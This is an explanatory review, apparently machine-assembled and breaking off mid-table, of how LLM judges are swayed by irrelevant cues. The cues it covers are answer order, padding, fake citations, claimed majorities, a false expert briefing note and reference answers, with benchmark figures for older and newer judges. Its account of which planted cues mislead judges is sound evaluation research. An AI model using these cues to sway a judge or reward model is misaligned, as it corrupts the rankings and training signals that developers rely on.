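# Biases of language models used as judges: bandwagon, beauty, self-preference and solution fixation

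## What is an LLM judge, and how is bias in one measured?

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. An LLM judge is an LLM that is asked to score an answer or pick the best of several. In most cases, another language model wrote those answers. A judge that also takes images as input is called a vision-language judge. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a simple program can mark a multiple-choice test but not a travel blog post.

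*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses of judges. In a benchmark, several models answer the same questions and the judge's verdicts are combined into a ranking. In training, the verdict is used as a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Faulty verdicts mislead people who read the ranking and, when used as rewards, shape the next model.

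### What a judge receives and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method, and later work still borrows its prompts. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives an instruction, the user's question and two answers labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. Under the instruction, the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a fixed code for A, B or a tie, which a script reads.

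In direct scoring, the judge sees only one answer and gives it a number, from 1 to 10 in the prompt of Zheng and colleagues. This saves much work when there are many models to rank, since twenty models make 190 pairs per question but only twenty single answers. However, direct scoring may miss a small difference that a side-by-side comparison would catch, and scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the developer switches to a different judge.

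Either format can include extra material to help the judge. One common aid is a reference answer, a correct or model answer that the judge sees next to the ones it must grade. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly calculated a bookshop bill of $280 when given the problem alone, but when it judged two answers and one gave $295, it also calculated $295 and declared that answer correct. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 verdicts. When the prompt included GPT-4's own independent solution as a reference, it did so in 3 of 20. The other common aid is a rubric, a written list of criteria by which the judge must score.

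To test how well an LLM judge matches human judgment, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers; including them lowers agreement to 66% and 63%. By either count, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, which explains why the method spread so fast.

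In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues named three biases. Position bias means favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt, and they tested for it by showing the judge two very similar answers in both orders. Verbosity bias means favouring an answer because it is longer. To test for it, they took answers containing a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, which added length but no information. Self-enhancement bias, an older name for self-preference, means that a judge rates its own output higher than its quality warrants. They compared each judge's verdicts on six models with human votes on the same models and found some gaps that suggested this bias, but concluded that they had too little data to determine whether it exists.

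### What counts as a bias

A judge is biased when a feature that is irrelevant to the task changes its verdict. A judge that cannot follow a difficult proof will make mistakes, but these are errors of ability unless they tend to favour some irrelevant feature. Which features are irrelevant depends on what the judge was supposed to assess. Attractive layout, for example, is relevant to whether a poster is good but not to whether a sum is correct.

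Ye and colleagues list twelve biases. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), also lists twelve, but some of them are different. An earlier benchmark, CoBBLEr, separated implicit biases, which arise from the answers as they stand, from induced ones, which appear when somebody adds a misleading cue (summarised in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, 2026). For the biases that matter most in current practice, it is more useful to sort them by where they come from.

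Some biases are inherent in the model. Every comparison involves order, length and authorship, and these can sway a judge even when nobody has planted a cue. Cognitive biases resemble well-known faults of human judgement. Bandwagon bias is favouring an answer because most people are said to prefer it, and beauty bias is favouring an answer or image for its attractive presentation when the task is about something else. The two groups overlap, since people are also swayed by the order of answers (position bias).

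The remaining biases come from material that developers supply to improve the judge. A reference answer can lead a judge to mark down a valid solution merely because it looks different from the reference, an effect called solution fixation. A briefing note can also distort a judge's scores. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes judges that can inspect a computer system before they rule on another model's work. In one case, a judge with no note confirmed that a database migration had transferred all 200 rows, and scored the run 0.99. When it was given a false note from a supposed expert who had "pre-screened" the run, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

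Most of this research concerns text. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that judges of images have received much less study.

### The CALM test, step by step

Ye and colleagues turned the definition into a procedure, CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), that needs no human graders. It starts with a question and two answers, one of which is known to be better. In one example, the question asks for the dot product (−3, 5) · (−2, 1). Both assistants get 11, but Assistant A sets out the multiplication neatly and Assistant B's explanation is more rambling, so the judge should pick A.

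The next step is to add a cue, a feature that should not change the verdict. Ye and colleagues had a language model invent a citation to a textbook on basic arithmetic, with an author, year and page number. They added it to Assistant B's answer, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and had the judge choose again. If the judge still picks A, the citation had no visible effect, but if it switches to B, the citation may be the reason.

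A cue must be strong enough to notice, yet leave the answer's correctness and meaning unchanged, because a change in either could justify a new verdict. For cues that depend on the content, such as padding, an emotional tone or a citation, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite each answer. Other cues are fixed sentences that fit any question, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question."

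The pairs come from two main sources. For questions in mathematics and science, GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers and was told to make the worse one equally correct and complete but less clear. The other 439 pairs come from public collections of preferred and rejected answers, on subjects from programming to role play. Ye and colleagues found larger effects in this second set, plausibly because the two answers are often close in quality, so it takes less to change the judge's choice. Self-preference does not fit this method, because no added cue can make the judge the author of a text. To measure that bias, they had judges score answers directly and compared the score a judge gave its own answers with the scores other judges gave them.

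### Robustness rate, consistency rate and excess

Language models do not always return the same verdict on the same prompt, so a changed verdict is weak evidence of bias on its own. As a control, CALM also runs the judge a second time on the original prompt, with no cue, and calculates two rates from the results.

- The robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added.
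- The consistency rate (CR) is the share that stay the same when the identical prompt is simply sent again.

Ye and colleagues reported both but did not subtract one from the other. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, did, and called the result the excess:

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Suppose a judge changes 12 of 100 verdicts when a cue is added and 4 of 100 when the same prompt is repeated without the cue. Its robustness rate is 0.88 and its consistency rate is 0.96. The excess is the difference between them, 0.08, or 8 verdicts in 100.

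The correction can overturn a conclusion. In the results of Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo changed about 14 of 100 verdicts after a note on the identity of one assistant, for instance that it was female or a refugee. That looks like prejudice. But the same judge also changed about 14 of 100 verdicts when it saw an unaltered prompt twice, which leaves an excess of roughly zero. A note about one assistant's love of pasta changed 27 of 100, and here an excess of about 13 remains. (The comparison is rough for the identity notes, because Ye and colleagues tested them on a smaller sample than they used for the consistency rate.)

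Lukassen and colleagues also show that the excess underestimates the cue's effect. Let q be the share of verdicts that the cue alone would change and r the share that chance alone would change. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict reversed by both the cue and chance ends up unchanged. If the two act independently, the observed share of changes is q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r, and subtracting r gives the excess, E = q(1 − 2r). In the worked example r is 0.04, so the true effect is 0.08 / 0.92, or about 8.7 in 100 instead of 8. For a judge that repeats only 91% of its verdicts, the excess is about 18% too low. They kept the uncorrected excess because independence is doubtful and because dividing by 1 − 2r magnifies the noise in the least consistent judges' results. If chance and the cue both tend to change close verdicts, the excess is even further below the true effect.

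Fallacy oversight is the one test in CALM where a sound judge should change its verdict. The cue makes the better answer's reasoning faulty but leaves its conclusion intact, so that answer becomes the worse one. The bias is the share of verdicts that stay the same beyond what chance explains.

### Why the cue must go on both answers

The excess counts changed verdicts, and whether a verdict can change depends on which answer contains the cue. A judge that dislikes padding will look robust if the experimenter pads only the worse answer, because the padding gives it one more reason to pick the better one. Its bias shows when the better answer is padded and loses comparisons it would otherwise have won. The reverse is true of a judge that likes padding. An experiment that pads only the better or only the worse answer will therefore miss half of the possible biases, and may even give biased judges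 better scores.

Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. A fake citation on the worse answer raised the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while one on the better answer lowered it to 41%. The models were avoiding the answer with the citation, whether it was better or worse, so the gain in accuracy did not come from better judgement.

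CALM padded only the worse answer. But padding, citations, emotional tone and notes on identity could each make a judge like an answer more or less, so a fair test has to try them on each answer in turn. A claimed majority or the name of a famous model needs to be tried on only one answer, because both count in favor of the answer they accompany.

### Two judges of 2024 and five of 2026

The judges tested in CALM are now old. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran CALM's tests, mainly to examine eight typed decision models, and gave the same prompts to seven ordinary LLM judges for comparison. Two of the seven, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, represent 2024, and the other five represent 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. All seven received CALM's instruction, including its request to ignore order, length and names.

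They kept nine of CALM's twelve biases and added three tests. They also corrected some of CALM's data. The released pairs always show the better answer first, which would make a judge that favors the first answer look accurate. They therefore put the better answer first in only half of the items. Many of the released citations belonged to other questions, so they generated new ones.

| Test | What changes in the prompt | Prompts |
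|---|---|---|
| Position | The two answers swap places | 439 |
| Verbosity | Padding on the worse answer | 500 |
| Verbosity, on better (added) | Padding on the better answer | 500 |
| Authority | Fake citation on the worse answer | 450 |
| Authority, on better (added) | Fake citation on the better answer | 450 |
| Sentiment | Cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone on either answer | 1,193 |
| Bandwagon | Claim that 60 to 90% of people prefer the worse answer | 1,756 |
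| Compassion fade | Name of a strong model on the worse answer, of a weak one on the better | 439 |
| Distraction | Irrelevant note about what one assistant likes to eat | 878 |
| Diversity | Note that one assistant belongs to one of six minority or disadvantaged groups | 5,268 |
| Neutral note (added) | Note that one assistant is a software engineer | 878 |
| Fallacy oversight | Broken reasoning in the better answer | 500 |

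Together with 972 original prompts, each sent twice, this makes 15,195 requests per judge. The neutral note is a control. If "software engineer" changes as many verdicts as "refugee" does, the judge is reacting to the presence of a note rather than to the identity in it.

With so many prompts, even a tiny effect passes a test of statistical significance. Among the typed decision models, 81 of 88 combinations of model and test showed a significant excess. Lukassen and colleagues therefore calculated a 95% interval around each excess by resampling the items 10,000 times, and counted an excess as a bias only if the lower end of its interval was above 5 in 100. For example, an excess of 14 in 100 with an interval from 8 to 20 counts as a bias, but an excess of 7 with an interval from 4 to 9 does not. Of the 81 significant results, no more than 43 meet this threshold. They admit that the threshold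 is a matter of judgement, and the number of biases depends on it. The median judge of 2026 has six biases with a threshold of 2 in 100 and three with a threshold of 10 in 100.

By this rule, swapped answers, claimed majorities and famous names no longer bias the judges of 2026. An emotional tone, a fake citation or padding on the better answer biases all five. Averaged over the twelve tests, the median judge of 2026 changes 9.7 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o.

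### What planted cues cannot show

Planting a cue in every prompt measures how a judge reacts to the cue, but not how often the cue appears in practice. Few real prompts contain a sentence about what 90% of people believe. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), which labels answers as the work of a human, an expert or a language model, among other things, states that its labels are synthetic and don't indicate who wrote the answers. Lukassen and colleagues, who use explicit identity notes, point out that identity in real text shows through names, dialect and choice of topic, so a judge that ignores the notes may still treat groups unequally. Real answers vary in padding and emotional tone all the time, so an excess of 10 for either is likely to matter more than the same excess for a claimed majority.

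The other weakness is that the rewrites may change more than the tone. An answer rewritten to sound angry may also be less clear, and a judge would then be right to mark it down. This concern is serious for the mathematics and science pairs, where the better answer differs from the worse mainly in clarity and coherence. Lukassen and colleagues' results are consistent with it. In the sentiment test, the particular prompt accounted for about 90% of the variation in whether an LLM judge's verdict flipped, so some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Those items may be hard for any model, or the rewrites may have made the answers worse in ways other than tone. Deciding between these explanations would require human ratings of the same texts, which nobody has collected. The fake citations raise a similar doubt. One credits Nelson Mandela with saying that the last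 step for a young bird is to leave its nest, and a judge is arguably right to distrust an answer with such a source.

The tests are also confined to pairwise comparison with a known better answer. They leave direct scoring unexamined, although many training rewards are scores.

Researchers can avoid planted cues by studying verdicts on unaltered answers. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, took more than 27,000 pairs of answers from human preference datasets and automatically extracted the features that predict which answer each of three LLM judges picks. They could then compare the judges' preferences with those of the human annotators, without starting from a list of suspected biases. This method is closer to real use, but features in real answers are often correlated, so a feature that predicts the verdict may not have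 caused it.

### Searching for biases that nobody listed

A catalogue of biases can only test for those its makers thought of. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) also plants cues in answers, but uses a language model to propose them. The search starts with seven known biases and a large set of answer pairs. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases, and the judge under study gives a verdict with an explanation. The search keeps the cases the judge got wrong and prompts it to explain its mistaken reasoning further, which tends to reveal more of that reasoning. The teacher then identifies biases in these explanations and merges duplicates.

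Lai and colleagues then test each candidate bias on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of answers in which one answer is objectively correct. The teacher model rewrites every wrong answer to appeal to the candidate bias. If the judge's error rate goes up, they add the bias to the list, and the next round starts from the longer list. They stopped after at most four rounds, when they were finding few new biases in most judges.

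The search covered seven small open models and found between 14 biases (in Qwen3-8B) and 48 (in Qwen2.5-1.5B) per model. One is a preference for novelty. Another, which Lai and colleagues call exact match bias, is a preference for answers that repeat a source or reference word for word, even when a different answer is equally good or better. The biased rewrites raised the error rate on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

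These counts deserve some caution because any rise in the error rate was enough for a bias to enter the list, a far lower bar than 5 in 100. The biases were also selected for raising errors on JudgeBench, so an average rise on JudgeBench is partly a result of that selection. The teacher altered only the wrong answers, so the search can find features that judges reward but not features they penalize.

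Lai and colleagues checked two alternative explanations. The rewrites might have turned wrong answers into right ones, but the share of pairs with matching answers rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. The rewrites might also have worked simply by making answers longer. On another benchmark, rewriting raised the error rates of two judges by about 21 points on average, and cutting the rewritten answers back to their original length shrank the rise to 2.2 points. Lai and colleagues reasonably conclude from the remaining rise that length does not explain the whole effect. But most of the rise disappeared when the extra text was cut, and since cutting an answer also removes some of the planted content, the experiment cannot show how much of that reduction was due to length.

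The search also produced a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. Lai and colleagues made ten biased versions of each JudgeBench pair, kept the 1,341 on which the model Qwen3-32B failed with the answers in both orders, and removed 163 after manual checks. On the remaining 1,178 pairs, GPT-4o picked the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, while the best of the five judges they tried, Doubao-Seed-1.6, erred on 20.4%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the pairs were selected from another judge's failures. It is more informative that the ten biases, which all came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, also misled much larger commercial models.

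## Do the order and length of answers still sway judges?

In 2023, the order and length of answers both had a large effect on verdicts. Order has much less effect on 2026 judges, and the effect of length has reversed, so they now tend to mark padded answers down.

### The judges of 2023

For their position test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, so the two answers were sometimes too similar for even a person to tell which was better. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Part of Claude-v1's bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56%, and its remaining bias favoured the second answer.

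The effect of answer order is hard to detect from the explanations judges write, because each explanation can look reasonable on its own. In one case, GPT-4 compared two answers on business etiquette in Japan. When answer A came first, GPT-4 called A more detailed and cited its advice on dress code and language. When answer B came first, it called B more detailed and cited its advice on eye contact and communication style.

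The judges differed more on the length test, in which a reworded copy of a list is placed before the original list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 2. One of the padded answers, on how genetic information flows from DNA to proteins, explained transcription and translation twice each. GPT-3.5 preferred it as more detailed, while GPT-4 identified the repetition. All three judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical, but Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 treated paraphrases as new content.

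### Why close pairs are the vulnerable ones

Position bias depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two answers. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, two models of similar strength, 67.5% of its verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped. When it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% did. Position bias also varies by subject. Zheng and colleagues found consistent verdicts on 86% of mathematics and coding questions but only 36% of humanities questions.

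Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined the same question on a far larger scale in *Judging the Judges*, with 15 judges, 22 tasks, answers from about 40 models and more than 150,000 evaluations. They confirmed that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on the length of the material in the prompt. Chance could not account for the bias, which varied considerably across judges and tasks.

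The likely reason is that order gives one answer a small advantage, which can tip a close decision but not a clear one. Evidence from 2026 fits this explanation. Lukassen and colleagues cite a test of Jev, one of the typed decision models, in which reversing the order of the answers changed 46% of the verdicts Jev had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 it had given with 0.9 or more. A position bias percentage therefore depends on both the judge and the pairs tested, and the same judge can look robust on one set and badly biased on another. Changed verdicts on close pairs have little effect on a ranking of models, but they all matter when each verdict is used as a reward or a filter.

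Shi and colleagues used three measures, which can point in different directions:

- Repetition stability is how reliably a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt.
- Position consistency is how often it picks the same answer after a swap.
- Preference fairness is the extent to which it avoids favouring one position, as *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) explains.

A judge can be very stable and still biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the judges tested (0.992), but its position bias (0.192) was among the worst. Such a judge repeats its verdict partly because the answers are in the same order each time.

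A judge can also change its verdicts when the answers are swapped without favoring either position overall. Lukassen and colleagues found that Perplexity Decider, a typed decision model, changed 8 of 100 verdicts beyond chance after a swap, but the changes in the two directions cancelled out. Measuring whether a judge favors one position takes many questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, and concludes that position bias depends on the judge. That conclusion agrees with Shi and colleagues, but a difference of four questions is too small to support it.

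### How the order effect has shrunk

Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs from public preference datasets. The first three columns of figures below show the percentage of verdicts that changed after the swap, the percentage that changed when the test was repeated without a swap, and how much larger the first figure is. The last two columns come from their padding tests and show how many percentage points an answer's share of the verdicts rose or fell when that answer was padded.

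| Judge | Changed after swap | Changed on repeat | Excess | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 41 | 4 | 37 | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26 | 5 | 21 | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 2 | 3 | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 9 | 6 | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 | 9 | 6 | −1 | −18 |

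Both 2024 judges clearly favoured the first answer. An answer moved to second place lost around 40 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than 20 with GPT-4o. With the 2026 judges, it lost at most 8. However, the excess is 6 for both Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5, with intervals from 2 to about 10, so a small order effect probably remains.

All eight typed decision models in the study, a new kind of judge, still showed a position bias, with an excess between 8 and 24 points, although their instructions told them to ignore the order. Some of them are modified versions of ordinary language models. Clef, for example, is built on Qwen3.8-27B, and the two change almost the same share of verdicts after a swap, 13.9% and 14.8%. Clef's excess is 14 points and Qwen's is 6 because the excess subtracts the share of verdicts a model changes on a plain repeat, which is zero for Clef and about 9% for Qwen.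 For somebody who asks a judge only once, the two are about equally unreliable.

### Why an audit of July 2026 still found 14.7%

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, report less reassuring results. They tested eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead a judge. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the verdicts of the four releases in the much stronger MiniMax M2 series. The newest of these releases, MiniMax-M2.7, had the 14.7% rate.

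Chance probably explains part of the difference from the results of Lukassen and colleagues. Yang and colleagues count all changed verdicts, including those that would have changed anyway. Counted this way, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 also change 15% of their verdicts, and about 9 of those 15 percentage points appear even when the prompt stays the same.

Yang and colleagues used a low temperature in their main runs, which makes a model's output less random. This does not guarantee stable verdicts, since Qwen3.8-27B changed 9% of its verdicts even at a temperature of zero. For the MiniMax judges, their data allow a rough estimate of how often verdicts change by chance. In a separate experiment, they sampled each judge several times at a higher temperature, and its errors on the same pair correlated at 0.66 to 0.71. At that correlation, two samples from a judge that is right 90% of the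 time disagree on 5 or 6 pairs in 100, and samples from a less accurate judge disagree on more. The number is probably smaller at the low temperature, so chance may explain a few of the 14.7 points but hardly all of them.

The other obvious explanation, the difficulty of the pairs, is less convincing than it seems. LLMBar is meant to be hard, but the best judge in the audit was right on 90% of LLMBar pairs, while the 2026 judges of Lukassen and colleagues were right on only 72 to 80% of theirs. Some of those errors may be faults in the data, because a "rejected" answer in a public preference dataset can be as good as the preferred one. But order should matter most when two answers are equally good, so this set should have exposed any large position bias. Misleading pairs may still make judges uncertain in a way that ordinary close pairs do not.

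The studies also have no judge in common, so MiniMax-M2.7 may be more sensitive to order than the five judges in the table. Running it on both sets of pairs, with repeats, would show whether it is. Until then, the evidence supports a small order effect in several leading judges and a possibly larger one in others.

Yang and colleagues found that more accurate judges were much less sensitive to order. Across their eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar had a correlation of −0.957 with the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. This is partly because a judge that changes its verdict on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so frequent changes keep its accuracy down.

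### Padding now counts against an answer

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. Padding the worse answer lowered the judge's accuracy from 86% to 72%, and padding the better one raised it to 95%. The judges of 2026 penalize padding instead. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, the median judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 85%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 94% to 75%. Padding the worse answer made almost no difference, because that answer was already losing nearly every comparison.

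Yang and colleagues measured verbosity bias by adding the same generic padding text to answers. The measured bias rate fell from 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B to roughly 13% for the MiniMax judges. Together, the two studies suggest that stronger judges no longer favor answers for being longer, but that some now penalize extra length too heavily.

### When is a preference about length a bias?

Whether judges favor length too strongly depends on what they should assess. Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that prefers the fuller answer to an open question may be right. Under the standard prompt, the judge is supposed to consider depth and level of detail but ignore length, which is awkward because these tend to go together in real answers. Rewarding length is clearly a bias when the additional text contains nothing new, as with the duplicated lists of 2023.

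Penalizing repetition is harder to classify as a bias. Padding wastes readers' time, so a judge is right to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Penalizing repetition becomes a bias when the judge's task is only to decide which answer is correct, or when a few redundant phrases outweigh a more important difference in quality.

In the padding test of Lukassen and colleagues, the judges broke the instruction to ignore length, but some of their changes may not be mistakes. In one item, the better answer calculates the price of a pen in three plain sentences. The worse answer reaches the same result in slang, with phrases such as "boom, you got the mag price". Padding makes the better answer slow and repetitive. It remarks, for example, that the magazine "interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book". This damages the clarity that made the answer better,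 so a person might reasonably switch to the slangy one.

Human ratings can help identify length bias in LLM judges, though they need careful interpretation. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three LLM judges rate answers from 25 models on several traits, including verbosity. Across the models, average word count correlated with the judges' average verbosity ratings at r = .87, but with the human ratings at only .44. Contreras interprets this as verbosity bias.

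These correlations do not show that the judges prefer long answers. The raters assessed verbosity rather than quality, and a verbosity rating should rise with the number of words. The gap between the two correlations is also smaller than it looks, because the human ratings were noisy. Their reliability was .31, so even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about .56, the square root of .31. Correcting for the noise raises the human figure from .44 to about .79, fairly close to the judges' .87. The uncorrected human figure is also very uncertain, with an interval from .08 to .73, because it is based on only 25 models. The judges may still rely somewhat more on sheer length than people do.

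### Judges that also see images

There is less evidence for vision-language judges, and it is somewhat older. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), a benchmark of judges that score answers to questions about images, includes an additional test of order and length with five judges and 200 samples. To test order, each judge compared two high-quality answers twice, with their positions reversed the second time. Some judges mostly kept their preference, while others often changed it. The judges were not given the same prompt twice, so these results include changes due to chance.

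To test the effect of length, Lee and colleagues padded each answer by hand with redundant or filler sentences that didn't change its meaning, then showed the judges the longer version beside the original in both orders. The judges did worse than in the order test, and some strongly favoured the longer version. Judges that did well on one test tended to do well on the other.

The two scores are not quite comparable, however. Lee and colleagues count a judge as robust to length only when it picks the shorter answer, so a judge that ignored length and chose at random would score only about 50%. This can make an indifferent judge look biased, but it cannot explain a strong preference for the padded version. That preference is closer to GPT-3.5 Turbo's than to that of the text judges of 2026. The models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so newer vision-language judges may also prefer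 unpadded answers.

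## Does a claimed majority sway a judge?

Bandwagon bias is the tendency to favour an answer that most people are said to prefer. The usual test adds one sentence to the judge's instruction, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question", without citing a poll or giving a reason. Answer order and length are part of every comparison, but a claim about what most people think is present only if somebody puts it in the prompt.

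Real prompts more often contain an earlier score, another model's label or a reviewer's objection, and these can put similar pressure on a judge.

### From CoBBLEr to the judges of 2026

Koo, Lee and colleagues included claimed majorities among the six biases in their benchmark CoBBLEr (2024). Lukassen and colleagues report that about 40% of its comparisons showed signs of bias, but this figure pools all six biases, so it is weak evidence about majorities alone. Ye and colleagues tested a sentence claiming a majority on 150 pairs of answers. Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on 439 pairs, with claimed majorities of 60 to 90%.

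| Judge | Verdicts changed per 100, beyond chance | Better answer picked without the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 15 | 56 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3 | 65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 72 |
| Perplexity Decider (built on Qwen3.8-27B) | 26 | 75 |
| Clef (built on Qwen3.8-27B) | 27 | 75 |

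GPT-4o reacted much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so most of the improvement came before 2026. The 6 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B does not count as a bias under the 5-in-100 rule, but it is too close to the threshold to exclude one.

The effect is larger among only the verdicts that the claim contradicts. The claim always backs the worse answer, so it can only persuade a judge that would otherwise have picked the better one. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the better answer on 56% of the original prompts. If nearly all of its extra changes went towards the claimed majority, the claim reversed about 27% of the verdicts it contradicted. The same calculation gives 7 or 8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 35% for Perplexity Decider.

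Perplexity Decider and Clef are typed decision models. Chance explained most of the gap between Clef and Qwen3.8-27B in the test of answer order, but it does not explain the gap here. Qwen changes 9 verdicts in 100 on a plain repeat. Adding those back brings its total to about 15, far below 26 or 27.

Susceptibility to a claimed majority therefore seems to depend on how developers turn a language model into a judge, as well as on the original model. Lukassen and colleagues cannot tell which step is responsible, because the decision models had extra training, received the request in a different form, wrote no explanation and gave their verdict as a probability. The missing explanation is a plausible cause, since a judge that first has to describe both answers may rely less on a hint. Asking Qwen3.8-27B for only a verdict would test this, but the researchers always asked it for an explanation.

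Five of the eight decision models in the study have a bandwagon bias, and all eight reacted more strongly to a claimed majority of 90% than to one of 60%. On roughly a fifth of the prompts, the claim moved the typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict, which matters if a developer uses the probability as a score.

### Is a majority evidence?

People often have good reason to take other people's opinions into account, so a judge that does the same may not be biased at all. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that answer A is better and then learns that a crowd prefers B. Crowds of this kind are right 70% of the time. If A is better, the crowd picks B by mistake with probability 0.3, and if B is better, it picks B with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the judge's new confidence in A:

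P(A is better | crowd prefers B) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

Confidence in A falls to about 39%, so the judge should switch to B. A judge that started 90% sure of A would still be 79% sure and should stay with A. In general, switching is correct when the crowd's accuracy is higher than the judge's initial confidence.

The decision models behave somewhat like this. When Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their tests, including the one with claimed majorities, the cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but 3% of those above 0.9. So the fact that a model changes its verdict more often when it is unsure is not enough to distinguish bias from sensible use of evidence.

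However, the calculation depends on the figure of 70%, and a sentence in a prompt gives no grounds for it. The "90%" is the share of people who supposedly prefer B, not how often such crowds are right. Somebody may also have made the claim up. Suppose one claim in ten reports a real poll and the rest back A or B at random. A claim for B then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.48 if A is better, and 0.52 if B is better. The judge's confidence in A drops only from 60% to 58%, so the judge should keep its verdict. If people mostly invent majorities for weak answers, as the experimenters did here, the claim should count slightly against B.

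Even a real poll may not belong in the judge's verdict, because developers usually want the judge's own assessment of the answers. If that assessment partly reflects the poll, anyone who later combines it with the poll results counts the poll twice.

The judges that followed the claimed majority had some grounds for doing so. The instruction tells them to ignore order, length and names, but it does not mention popularity. The claim also appears in the instruction, where a judge could reasonably take it as information from the developer. Placing the claim inside one of the answers would be a fairer test of whether an answer's author can manipulate the judge.

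### Why a popularity claim sometimes raises accuracy

A judge can also treat a claimed majority as a reason for suspicion. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) audited judges of computer code on 5,352 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The tasks were writing code, repairing it and writing tests for it. A note in the prompt said that 90% of developers in an earlier pilot had preferred the style of Assistant A, and that nobody had reported a preference about Assistant B. The note always favored A, while the correct answer appeared once as A and once as B.

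The table shows the percent accuracy of two small open models before and after Zhao and colleagues added the note. The last column is the average of the two orders.

| Judge and task | Correct answer is A | Correct answer is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, writing code | 67.5 → 61.3 | 75.4 → 76.0 | 71.5 → 68.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, repair | 74.4 → 69.8 | 79.8 → 84.3 | 77.1 → 77.1 |
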